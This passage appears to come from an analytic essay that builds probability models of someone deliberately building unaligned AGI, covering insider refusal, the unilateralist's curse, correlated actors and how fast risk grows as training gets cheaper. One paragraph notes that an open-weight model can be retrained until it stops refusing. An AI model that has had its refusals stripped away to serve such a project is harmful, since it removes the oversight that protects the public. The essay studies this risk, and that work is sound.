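If many capable actors had come and gone without a deliberate build, it would be tempting to conclude that p must be tiny. Suppose n actors have each had one chance to build unaligned AGI and none has. If the true value is p, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. A standard way to find the highest p that still fits the record is to look for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

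upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26 percent for 10 actors, 9.5 percent for 30 and 1 percent for 300. For a larger number of actors, n, it is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

These bounds are very weak compared with the values of p that matter. After 30 actors have held back, p could still be as high as 9.5 percent, which would give a 95 percent chance that at least one of the next 30 would build. A p of zero also fits the record perfectly. To show that p is below 0.01 percent, the level that keeps the total risk from 100 actors under 1 percent, about 30,000 actors would have to hold back without exception. Somebody will probably have used a new kind of AGI to change the world, for better or worse, before that many actors are able to build it.

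The real record is even weaker evidence, because nobody has been able to build AGI, so n is zero and the formula sets no limit on p. Using the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP as a stand-in would give an upper bound of 22 percent, but a company that aligns a chatbot in order to sell it has not shown what it would do with a system that could replace humanity.

Ten actors observed for three years make 30 actor-years, which gives a bound of 9.5 percent a year. Counting years instead of actors helps less if the actors have settled convictions, because their third year of restraint then adds very little evidence to the first two.

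A record can also show no attempts because nobody noticed them. Deliberate builders have strong reasons to hide their work, and a failed project might never become known outside the organization. If outsiders would learn of only half of all attempts, the bound for 30 actors rises from 9.5 to 19 percent. The earliest capable actors will probably be large companies and states, so their restraint would be poor evidence about the smaller and stranger actors who come later.

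Evidence about how an attempt would work is therefore more useful than a count of refusals. The most important evidence of this kind is how many people a builder needs to cooperate.

### The insider filter

A leader who wants to build unaligned AGI usually cannot do it alone. Engineers have to write the code, managers have to assign the chips, and somebody has to pay the bills. If the project needs 20 insiders to go along with it, and each independently does so with probability 0.9, it survives with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Even a mostly compliant staff would therefore usually stop it. This lowers P(commands the resources), since a leader whose staff refuse does not really command the resources.

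The table shows how this likelihood depends on team size. Three of the sizes come from the history of GPT-3: OpenAI's core team had 25 people, Meta's had 11, and Rethink Priorities thought the smallest team that could have replicated the model in 2022 would have had four.

| Insiders who must agree | Projects that survive if each agrees with probability 0.9 | If each agrees with probability 0.99 |
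|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 11 | 31% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 25 | 7% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

The last column shows what happens if the leader recruits believers. A founder who wants to replace humanity would look for people who agree, and meetings such as Faggella's make them easier to find. With 20 insiders, raising the chance that each one agrees from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the survival rate from 12 to 82 percent. The filter is therefore strong in an ordinary company whose leader comes to want this, but weak in a group that formed around the idea.

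Secrecy also weakens it. Most people on a large project see only their own part, and an engineer who speeds up a training run doesn't have to know what goals the finished system will have. If only five of the 20 understand the plan, 59 percent of projects survive. A leader could also mislead the rest by presenting the project as a handover to a benevolent AI. The popularity of handover might raise p after all in this way, because staff who already expect to give up control would have less reason to be suspicious when somebody took it away.

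The arithmetic also assumes that a single refusal ends the project. That is realistic if the person who refuses tells a regulator or a journalist, but the refusal has much less effect if they just resign and the leader replaces them. A project that can tolerate two refusals out of 20 survives 68 percent of the time.

Nobody knows how often insiders would refuse, but there are signs that people who disapprove don't always do so. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, yet that development continues. One man who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other. Teslo has also said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force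 to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These people presumably hope that what they are building will be aligned, so they might well refuse a project that they knew was not. But the habit of carrying on despite misgivings would let such a project survive.

Falling costs weaken the filter because cheaper projects tend to need fewer people. AI that writes code and runs experiments reduces the number further. An AI assistant might also refuse to help, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. But an actor with an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing, then run as many copies as the actor can afford. Unlike the members of a human team, who would each make their own moral judgments, the copies would all behave in much the same way.

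The fall in costs may therefore raise p as well as N. Suppose that, however far costs fall, 1 percent of capable actors have a leader who would try to build unaligned AGI, and each insider agrees with probability 0.9. When a project needs 25 insiders, p is about 0.07 percent, and with ten actors the total chance of a deliberate build is 0.7 percent. If costs fall until there are 300 actors but a project still needs 25 insiders, the total chance rises to 19 percent. If a project then needs only four, p rises to about 0.7 percent and the total chance to 86 percent.

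## When actors differ, share influences or react to one another

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that all actors are equally willing to build unaligned AGI and decide independently. Without those assumptions, the same number of actors and the same average p can give almost any answer. Each row of the table describes 100 actors with an average p of 1 percent, where p is a single overall chance.

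| How willing the 100 actors are | Chance of at least one builder |
|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance, independently of the others | 63% |
| Two have a 50% chance each, and 98 would never build | 75% |
| One is certain to build, and 99 would never build | 100% |
| There is a 10% chance that everyone's p is 10%, and otherwise it is zero | 10% |
| All 100 copy a single decision, which has a 1% chance of being "build" | 1% |

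The expected number of builders is one in every row. With one certain builder, there is always exactly one. With equal and independent actors, there are sometimes two or three, and 37 percent of the time there are none. When all actors share a p that is either 10 percent or zero, there is a one in ten chance of about ten builders and a nine in ten chance of none. If one builder is enough for a catastrophe, the other nine hardly matter, so it is safer for builders to be concentrated in a few outcomes than spread across many.

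The table also shows the full range of possible totals. The total is at least the p of the most willing actor and at most the sum of all the p's, so here it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. The range is much narrower with few actors. For 12 developers with an average p of 1 percent, it runs from 1 to 12 percent, and the simple formula gives 11 percent.

### Some actors are more willing than others

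Known differences between actors raise the total. Suppose two actors have an average p of m. If they are equally willing, both hold back with probability (1 − m)². If one has a p of m + s and the other a p of m − s, both hold back with probability (1 − m − s)(1 − m + s), which is (1 − m)² − s². The gap between them therefore makes restraint by both less likely. The same is true of larger groups, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. (Mathematicians call this the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.)

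Differences between actors have little effect on the chance that at least one builds AGI, unless one is close to certain to build it, such as a founder who has already recruited a team of believers. If 50 actors each have a 2 percent chance of building it and 50 have no chance, the total is 63.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent if all 100 have a 1 percent chance. If ten actors have a 10 percent chance and 90 have none, the total is still only 65 percent.

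A bigger practical problem is that newcomers may change the average p. Suppose ten large companies and states each have a p of 0.1 percent, and falling costs then add 200 small groups with a p of 1 percent each. Applying the first ten actors' p to all 210 would give a total of 19 percent, but the correct figure would be 87 percent.

Differences between actors raise the total chance that at least one builds AGI only if those differences are known. Suppose each actor has a separate 1 percent chance of being a fanatic who is certain to build, and nobody can tell who is one. There could be no fanatics, one or several, and the total is again 63 percent. An outsider who knows only that each actor has a 1 percent chance of building can use the simple formula, however much the actors differ, as long as their differences are independent.

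### Doubt about a p that everyone shares

Uncertainty about something all the actors share has the opposite effect. For example, nobody may know how strongly human nature, or the need for cooperative staff, holds people back from building unaligned AGI. If p is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent for everyone, its average is 1 percent. With 100 actors, the chance that everyone holds back is 100 percent if p is zero and 13 percent if p is 2 percent. These average to 57 percent, so the chance of at least one builder is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if p were known to be 1 percent.

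The chance that everyone holds back, (1 − p)^N, falls steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out. On a curve of that shape, the average of the values at two points is higher than the value at their midpoint. By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about a shared p therefore always makes it more likely that everyone holds back than if p were known to equal its average.

Sotos writes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that any spread around the average P, the yearly chance that one person ends civilization, would lower the chance of survival, so a model with the same P for everyone gives the best case. This is true if the spread represents known differences between people, as in Sotos's example of one person who learns the technology specifically to end civilization, but false if it represents doubt about a P that everyone shares.

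In one of Sotos's examples, 10,000 people each have a P of one in ten million, and civilization has an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. If P were instead the same unknown value for everyone, equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, the chance of surviving 700 years would be 62 percent. The chance of survival would never fall below 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that P is zero.

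Restricting p to either zero or 2 percent is artificial. A beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, describes the doubt more smoothly. Its parameters are a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average p is 1 percent, but p is probably far smaller. It has an even chance of being below about 0.006 percent and a 6 percent chance of being above 5 percent.

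The beta distribution makes it easy to learn from refusals. After n actors have held back, the chance that the next one builds is a/(a + b + n), or 0.1/(10 + n) with these numbers. It is 1 percent for the first actor, 0.5 percent for the 11th if the first ten held back, and about 0.09 percent for the 101st if the first 100 did. Each refusal is evidence that the shared p is low. The chance that all of the first 100 hold back is

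(9.9/10) × (10.9/11) × (11.9/12) × … × (108.9/109) = 78 percent

which leaves a 22 percent chance of at least one builder.

| Number of actors | Total chance if p is known to be 1% | Total chance with the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.999% | 50% |

With the beta distribution, multiplying the number of actors by ten reduces the chance that everyone holds back by only about a fifth. Reaching a 95 percent chance of at least one builder would take roughly 100 trillion actors, compared with 299 when p is known to be 1 percent.

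These results depend on how much weight the distribution puts near zero. With a = 1 and b = 99, the average is still 1 percent, but p is much less likely to be tiny. The total is then 50 percent for 100 actors and 99 percent for 10,000. No data can yet settle which distribution is better.

A small p is therefore enough, given enough actors, only if p is reliably above some level. The chance that at least one actor builds AGI is roughly the chance that the shared p is greater than 1/N. Someone who thinks 1,000 actors would make a deliberate build nearly certain has to be nearly sure that p is well above one in a thousand. An average estimate of 1 percent isn't enough, because that average could come from a small chance that p is high.

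On the other hand, a shared p near zero is hard to believe once there are thousands of capable actors. The motives of omnicidal groups and successionists don't all depend on one fact about human nature, and a cult could be willing even if no company was. The more p depends on motives particular to each actor, the closer the total gets to the simple formula's result.

### Laws, suppliers and ideas in common

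Many real actors buy chips from the same few suppliers, obey the same laws and read the same arguments. These shared influences can change the average p and can also make the actors' choices correlated, two effects that are easy to confuse.

Suppose each of 100 actors has a 2 percent chance of building unless a safeguard stops it, and safeguards work half the time. If each actor is in a different country and each country's safeguard fails independently, each actor's p is 1 percent and the chance of at least one build is 63 percent. If there is only one safeguard, such as a chip supplier that screens all its customers, p is still 1 percent on average, but the chance of at least one build falls to 43 percent because the safeguard fails for every actor or for none. When it does fail, that chance is 87 percent, and there is no other safeguard to stop a build. This comparison assumes that the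 single safeguard is as reliable as each of the separate ones.

Existing institutions may already hold many actors back at once. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses cooling the planet by releasing sulfate particles high in the atmosphere, which most cities should be able to afford. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start such a project against the wishes of the rest of the world, since countries are used to settling matters like this through long negotiations. By the simple argument, however, somebody would be almost certain to do it, because there are so many possible actors. Armstrong's view is an intuition about something nobody had yet tried, but it illustrates how the number of capable actors, N, can be large while the probability that any given one acts, p, is close to zero.

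Armstrong does not apply this reassurance to advanced AI. Institutions mostly adapt to problems that have happened before, so they are weak when disasters are rare and extreme, when regulation is poor, or when the technology is new. All three conditions apply to future AI. Governments have done more about AI since 2016, but no rule yet binds everyone who might build AGI.

Many opinions can count as only a few if they come from the same source. The blog post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gives the example of a population in which 90 percent belong to one religion and take their view on some topic from the same guru. Their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion. If 90 of 100 actors copied one leader and the other ten decided for themselves, there would be only 11 separate decisions. If each had a 1 percent chance of favoring the replacement of humanity, the chance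 that at least one would do so would be about 10 percent. However, if the leader came to favor it, 90 actors would be willing at once. Successionism could spread this way among AI developers, who live close together and read one another's work.

### Reacting to a warning or a first attempt

A warning event, such as an AI system that escapes control and does limited harm, could lower everyone's p. If it cut p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent before any of 100 actors had decided, the total would fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. If it came after 30 of them had decided, the total would still be 31 percent. A warning might also encourage an actor who wants a disaster.

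Imitation can't begin until one actor has made an attempt, so it matters only if the first unaligned AGI isn't fatal. Suppose there is a 63 percent chance of a first attempt, and each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of being stopped. If a failed first attempt scares everyone else off, the chance of a catastrophe is about 6 percent. If it inspires five imitators, the chance that at least one of the six attempts succeeds is 47 percent once a first attempt has been made, and the overall risk is 30 percent. Publicity about a failed attempt could lower the risk by warning regulators or raise it by showing others what is possible.

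People can also imitate restraint. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who could see one another's information did better in larger groups than in groups of four. Participants who could see only what others did performed equally well in both. One likely reason is that people partly copy what they see, so each extra action contains less new information than it seems to. If AI developers hold back partly because others do, 100 refusals are weaker evidence about their real motives than 100 decisions made without seeing what others chose, and a single defection might lead many other developers to stop holding back.

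### The unilateralist's curse

Even actors who all want the same thing can do harm if they judge an action's effects differently. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

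In their model, each of N agents goes ahead if its estimate of a project's value (the true value V plus a random error) is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. If the project is harmful, so that V is negative, an agent correctly holds back when its error is below −V. The chance that one agent wrongly goes ahead is therefore

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − F(−V)^N.

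Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil field is usually the one who most overestimated how much oil it holds. As a group grows, its highest estimate gets further from the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 too high, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 too high. If any one of 20 agents can start a project with a true value of −1, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will overestimate its value enough to go ahead.

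Even in this model, a large number of actors doesn't always lead to disaster. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, prove that the chance of a mistake approaches 100 percent as the number of actors grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the project is worse than that. In that case nobody would mistake the project for a good one, so any number of well-meaning actors would be safe. This exception might apply to an AGI that was obviously hostile, but probably not to one that merely seemed well behaved.

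The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Good projects then fail too often, because the most pessimistic member decides. For a dangerous AGI project, such a veto would help, because a single worried engineer who held it could stop the project.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity." When people acting for the common good could each take or block a step alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this in several ways.

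Actors who disagree about whether to proceed can share evidence and talk. This is often the best method, but they may not know who the others are, or the information may be too dangerous to share. Each actor can also correct its own estimate to allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. Or actors can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, for instance by holding a majority vote or imagining how one would go. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines.

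In the model, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, helps a lot, because one judgement is less biased than the most extreme of five. A group with this rule does almost as well as one that uses complicated statistics. But nobody would accept such a rule in practice, and it would leave the decision to one person's prejudices.

One objection is that people who ignored the majority have done the world a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than their failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that some excess boldness did them good.

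In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues add that even if disobedience has paid off hundreds of times, this could have been luck, because many of those cases may have depended on a single fact, that science and invention turned out to benefit humanity. They compare this to one big bet in which many people took part. Similarly, a long record of technologies that turned out well is weaker evidence about AGI than the number of technologies suggests.

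### Do people hold back as their numbers grow?

If everyone understood the curse, p would fall as N rose, and the simple formula would exaggerate the risk from well-meaning actors. An example that the working paper uses briefly helps show why. Each agent sees a red or green light that indicates with 75 percent accuracy whether a project is good. Suppose there are three agents and the project is equally likely to be good or bad.

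An agent who sees a green light thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the project is good. But its choice makes a difference only if the other two agents hold back. If those two each act only on their own light, they both hold back only when both see red. One green light and two red ones imply a 25 percent chance that the project is good, so the agent who saw green should hold back too.

However, if all three agents reason like this and never act, no one can infer from their inaction what they saw. A green light would then be a good reason to go ahead. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* resolves this circularity by having agents randomize whether they act on a green light. With 15 agents, each should act on a green light about 15 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them launches a bad project is then 43 percent, compared with 99 percent if they all act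 whenever they see green. With 100 agents, each should act on green about 2 percent of the time, and the chance of a bad launch is still only 42 percent.

For a bad project, each agent's probability p of starting it falls from 3.6 percent to 0.55 percent as the group grows from 15 to 100, so Np stays at about 0.55. Rational agents therefore stop the risk from growing with N, but they don't remove it. Their caution can also block good projects, which have an 18 percent chance of never starting when there are 15 agents. The agents also have to know roughly how many others could act, which would be hard if some AGI projects were secret.

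Experiments suggest that people are much less careful than this. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios in which any one person could make a risky event happen. In others, members of the public played games for money. The people who could impose the event always shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would help.

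Participants generally acted too often. Many imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes turned down an option that looked good. The tendency to act was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

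In a computer simulation of Baldava, the fifth experiment in *Unilateralist*, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case everyone has to accept B. Each player gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes and has a stated chance of being right, from 51 to 100 percent. Before seeing the clue, each player decides how strong it would have to be for them to choose B.

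The table compares Baldava's estimate of the average threshold from the experimental data with the equilibrium threshold, which no player could improve on if everyone else used it too. The prize in these figures is one cent.

| Players | Average threshold people set | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 77.0% | 96.8% |
| 100 | 78.2% | 98.1% |

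Groups of three set their threshold almost exactly right, perhaps by accident, because people hardly adjust it when the group gets bigger. If the prize is in A and every player uses the average threshold, the chance that somebody wrongly forces the group to open B is 17 percent with three players and 94 percent with 50. With the equilibrium threshold, it would be about 6 percent for 50 players. Raising the prize to a dollar makes people demand clues 4.4 points stronger, although the size of the prize doesn't affect the best strategy. This makes groups of three a little too cautious but is far too small to help groups of 50.

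Part of the problem is that people find it hard to reason about situations that may not occur. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, separates this difficulty from the mistake of overlooking the link between what other people do and what they know. Many participants had trouble with hypothetical situations but didn't overlook this link, and a similar share did overlook it. An agent needs to avoid both mistakes to see why its own judgment in favor of going ahead isn't enough.

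Companies with expert advisers and months to decide may do better than people playing for a dollar, although the scenario studies included professionals. The finding about responsibility is more encouraging for the period when few developers can build AGI, because they are a small group and know how much is at stake. Falling costs would add actors who feel less responsible, which would weaken restraint.

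### When the goal itself is different

This model doesn't cover someone who builds unaligned AGI on purpose. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists shared goals as the first condition for the curse. Without shared goals, other actors' refusal is no longer evidence that the project is bad by one's own standards, so the argument for deferring to them fails. If 99 companies decline to build an AGI that would replace humanity, a successionist, who wants that replacement, learns only that those companies want to keep humanity, and has no new reason to think replacement is bad.

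A well-meaning agent that imagines nobody else will act infers that the others know something it doesn't, and becomes more cautious. The same thought can encourage a deliberate builder, who concludes that AGI won't be built unless they build it themselves. A successionist who had hoped to leave the work to someone else might therefore become more willing after seeing everyone else refuse.

Voting has no more effect on such an actor. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each change the climate alone. Four agree to obey a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote too but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the four might be right to exclude the fifth, partly because doing so would give nations a reason to accept the result. But the threat of exclusion is weak against a country that can act without permission, and even weaker against a group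 that wants to kill everyone.

Better reasoning therefore changes which actors are the main danger. If well-meaning actors behaved like the rational agents in the example with the lights, the expected number of mistaken launches would stay at about 0.55 regardless of the number of actors. If each actor also had an independent 0.1 percent chance of deliberately building unaligned AGI, the expected number of deliberate builds would be 0.1 with 100 actors and 10 with 10,000.

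The remedies could still work among people who share an unusual goal. Suppose ten successionists each want a worthy successor to humanity, and any of them could launch one. Each might wrongly believe that their own design would be valuable, so the most mistaken of the ten would tend to go first. A careful successionist should take the other nine's doubts seriously and might wait for years. But conformity can also keep a dangerous group together. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The public is safer if each boss leaves as soon as it seems best to him, and a group planning to replace humanity would likewise be less dangerous if its members were quick to leave.

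## How quickly the risk builds as the number of actors grows

If falling training costs keep adding capable actors, the yearly risk that someone deliberately builds unaligned AGI keeps rising, and calculations that assume a fixed number of actors will date the danger much too late. Suppose N₀ actors can build AGI at the start and their number grows at a continuous rate g, reaching N₀e^(gt) after t years. Suppose also that each actor has the same independent chance p of deliberately building unaligned AGI in a given year.

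The total risk still depends on actor-years, but each year now adds more of them than the year before. Over t years they come to N₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g. Multiplying this by p gives the expected number of attempts, and the chance of at least one attempt reaches 50 percent when the expected number is ln 2, or about 0.69. Setting the two equal

pN₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g = ln 2

and solving for t gives the median time to the first deliberate build:

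t = ln(1 + g·ln 2/(pN₀))/g

Sotos derived this extension in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. It generalizes a model from an earlier paper. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) proposes that humans have seen no sign of aliens because any species able to build rockets soon learns to redesign its own genetic chemistry, and then some individual uses that knowledge to kill everyone.

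Suppose ten actors can build AGI at the start, and each has a probability p of 0.1 percent a year of deliberately doing so. The chance that at least one has built it reaches 50 percent after 693 actor-years. If the number of capable actors, N, stays at ten, that takes 69 years. If N grows at a rate g of 0.5, or 1.65-fold a year, the median time to a deliberate build is only 7.1 years. If g is 1.36, N grows 3.9-fold a year, matching the fall in price when hardware improves 1.3-fold and algorithms threefold each year. The median is then 3.3 years, by which time there are about 950 capable actors.

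These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured p and the timeline starts only when ten actors can build AGI, which may happen soon, much later or never. Allison and Herzog handle a similar uncertainty about AI's effect on nuclear proliferation by working through three paths (a plateau, steady improvement and a massive acceleration) instead of predicting one.

If the number of actors grows, the risk is small at first and then rises very fast. At the slower growth rate, the chance of at least one deliberate build is 1.3 percent after one year, 20 percent after five and 95 percent after ten. At the faster rate, it rises from 10 percent after two years to 82 percent after four. A few early years without a build would therefore be weak evidence that none will happen later.

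Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calculates that if 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one in a million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median survival time is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. Both figures assume that the number of biologists stays constant. If the number instead started at 3,000 and grew tenfold every ten years, the median would be about 17 years.

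### Plausible growth rates

A few published figures give a rough idea of g. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asserts in *AGI Ruin* that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. Going from one actor to six in two years means a g of about 0.9. With one actor at the start and a p of 0.1 percent a year, the median would be 7.2 years. Yudkowsky offers the claim as a judgement, without a calculation, but it is consistent with how closely followers have trailed leaders so far.

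Epoch AI's forecasts of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP imply a g of 0.6 to 0.7 between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. The number of models forecast by 2030 differs almost ninefold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but the growth rate is nearly the same. At that rate, a ninefold difference in N₀ moves the median by only about three years. However, these forecasts count models, and the number of developers able to reach a fixed capability could grow faster or more slowly.

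The number of actors grows much more slowly close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect about seven new models a year within a factor of three of the largest training run, with no clear trend. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number within a factor of ten grows by 11 percent a year. If N grew at that rate from ten actors, the median wait would be 20 years, compared with 69 for a constant N, because even slow growth adds up over a long wait.

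### Large cuts in willingness, short delays

Now suppose that better laws, or staff who are more willing to refuse, cut p tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year.

| Growth of N | Median time if p is 0.1% a year | Median time if p is 0.01% a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 years | 693 years | 624 years |
| 1.65-fold a year (g = 0.5) | 7.1 years | 11.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.9-fold a year (g = 1.36) | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.7 years |

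When N grows at rate g, a tenfold cut in p delays the risk by roughly the time N takes to grow tenfold, which is ln 10/g, or about 2.3/g. This is because ten times as many actors, each a tenth as willing, pose the same yearly risk. Each further tenfold cut would add about the same number of years. If N were constant, a tenfold cut would make the wait ten times as long.

Human aging works in a similar way. The death rate of adults doubles about every eight years of age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* traces this pattern to the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who found in 1825 that the death rate rises exponentially with age. A drug that halved the death rate at every age would add about eight years to a person's life rather than doubling it, because a person of 68 would have the death rate of a person of 60 without the drug. The formula for the first deliberate build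 is the median of the Gompertz distribution.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky's argument that if the most powerful actors all hold back together, they only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. Most of his essay is about builders who fail to align an AGI, not builders who don't want to, but the arithmetic applies to both.

If the first ten actors were certain never to build unaligned AGI and every later actor had a 0.1 percent chance of building it each year, the first ten's restraint would delay the median by about ten weeks at the slower growth rate and by less than two weeks at the faster one. The delay is short because newcomers account for nearly all the actor-years.

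But the leaders also affect g, because their spending pays for much of the research that makes training cheaper, and their published methods and released weights help others follow. If they stopped all of this and growth fell from 3.9-fold to 1.65-fold a year, the median would move from 3.3 to 7.1 years. That 3.8-year delay is more than twice the delay from a tenfold cut in p. So the extreme case is a fair measure of what leaders achieve by refusing to build unaligned AGI themselves, but it leaves out what they could do to slow g.

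Removing a single actor also has less effect as the number of actors grows. Sotos shows that the effect of one extra actor on the median shrinks with the square of the number of existing actors. With ten actors and a p of 0.1 percent a year, an eleventh shortens the 69-year median by 6.3 years. With 100 actors, the median is about seven years, and one more shortens it by 25 days. These figures hold N constant apart from the added actor. Sotos argues from this that the first superintelligence would hardly matter in a world where thousands of people can already end civilization. The arithmetic about individuals is sound, but the argument treats a superintelligence as one more dangerous individual, which seems doubtful.

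### Willingness as a lasting trait

All these calculations give each actor a new chance of building AGI every year. If willingness is instead a lasting trait, such as a settled conviction, p applies only once per actor. The chance of at least one deliberate build then depends on how many actors have ever become capable, not on how long they have been capable.

If p is 1 percent, the total risk reaches 50 percent when there are 69 actors (N = 69). If the number of actors starts at ten and grows 3.9-fold a year, that takes 1.4 years. If p is 0.1 percent, it takes 693 actors and 3.1 years, so cutting p tenfold again delays the 50 percent point by about 1.7 years.

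At this growth rate, a single 0.1 percent chance per actor leads to a deliberate build slightly sooner than a 0.1 percent chance every year, which has a median of 3.3 years. This is because most actors became capable only recently. The average actor has been capable for about nine months, so the yearly chance has not had time to add up to 0.1 percent. When N grows 1.65-fold a year, the average actor has been capable for about two years, and the yearly chance leads to a build sooner, with a median of 7.1 years compared with 8.5 for the single chance.

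It hardly matters which reading of p is right while N is growing fast, but it matters a great deal once growth stops, because lasting traits would then add no more risk, while yearly chances would go on adding it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of catastrophic AI failures. One part of the danger accrues for every month that a powerful system is in use, and the other only when developers advance to a stronger system, so a pause in development stops only the second part.

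### If the growth stops

Sotos warns that exponential growth soon becomes nonsensical in his model, and the same is true here. Starting from ten, N would exceed the number of people on Earth after about 15 years at the faster rate and 41 years at the slower one.

Suppose the number of actors, N, grows 3.9-fold a year until it reaches 100, after 1.7 years, and then levels off. If p is a fixed 0.1 percent chance that any given actor is the kind that would deliberately build AGI, the total chance of a deliberate build never goes above 9.5 percent. If p is instead a 0.1 percent chance per actor per year, the total passes 50 percent after eight years and keeps climbing towards 100 percent.

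If N levels off, reducing p also becomes valuable again. When p is a yearly chance, a tenfold cut moves the median from eight years to 70, whereas it adds only 1.7 years if N keeps growing. When p is the chance that an actor has the trait, the same cut lowers the permanent ceiling on risk from 9.5 percent to 1 percent. Limiting N and lowering p therefore achieve more in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

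A single unusually dangerous actor could push the total above the 9.5 percent ceiling, however. Sotos points out that an actor three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three ordinary ones, at least while no single probability is above about 10 percent. A newcomer with a 10 percent chance would count as about a hundred ordinary actors here and would raise the total to 19 percent.

Turnover also matters, because the capable actors can change even if their number stays the same. If 5 of the 100 were replaced by new actors each year, the total risk would pass 50 percent after about 120 years, by which time about 700 different actors would have been capable of building AGI. A new chief executive with different convictions could also count as a new actor. Over long periods, such changes make the trait reading behave like the yearly one.

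Uncapped growth with a yearly chance best fits a world where training keeps getting cheaper and each actor's willingness comes and goes. Uncapped growth with a trait suits small groups that form around an idea. The low permanent ceiling requires both settled convictions and a barrier to entry that remains as prices fall.

Few barriers would limit the number of actors for long. Epoch AI expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow the growth of investment in the largest training run from about threefold a year to 20 percent a year after 2030, but these shortages matter much less once a capability is cheap to train. More durable limits would be the finite number of organizations, an enforced licensing system, or secrecy about a method that nobody else could rediscover.

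The number of states with nuclear weapons seems to have levelled off. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* counts nine, the same nine as 30 years earlier (including North Korea, which didn't test a bomb until 2006). Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls this a counterexample to the common belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely. It explains that the great majority of states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb, and almost all of them stuck to that decision.

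Only the number of states that have the bomb levelled off, though, not the number that could build it. States that could build it but didn't still count toward N. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that most capable actors can hold back for decades than that N will stop growing, and it mostly favors the trait reading. Argentina and Brazil are exceptions, because they ended their nuclear weapons programs when military rule gave way to civilian government, and a later government could become willing again. Building a bomb is also very different from wanting to destroy humanity, so we can't use the record to estimate p for AGI.

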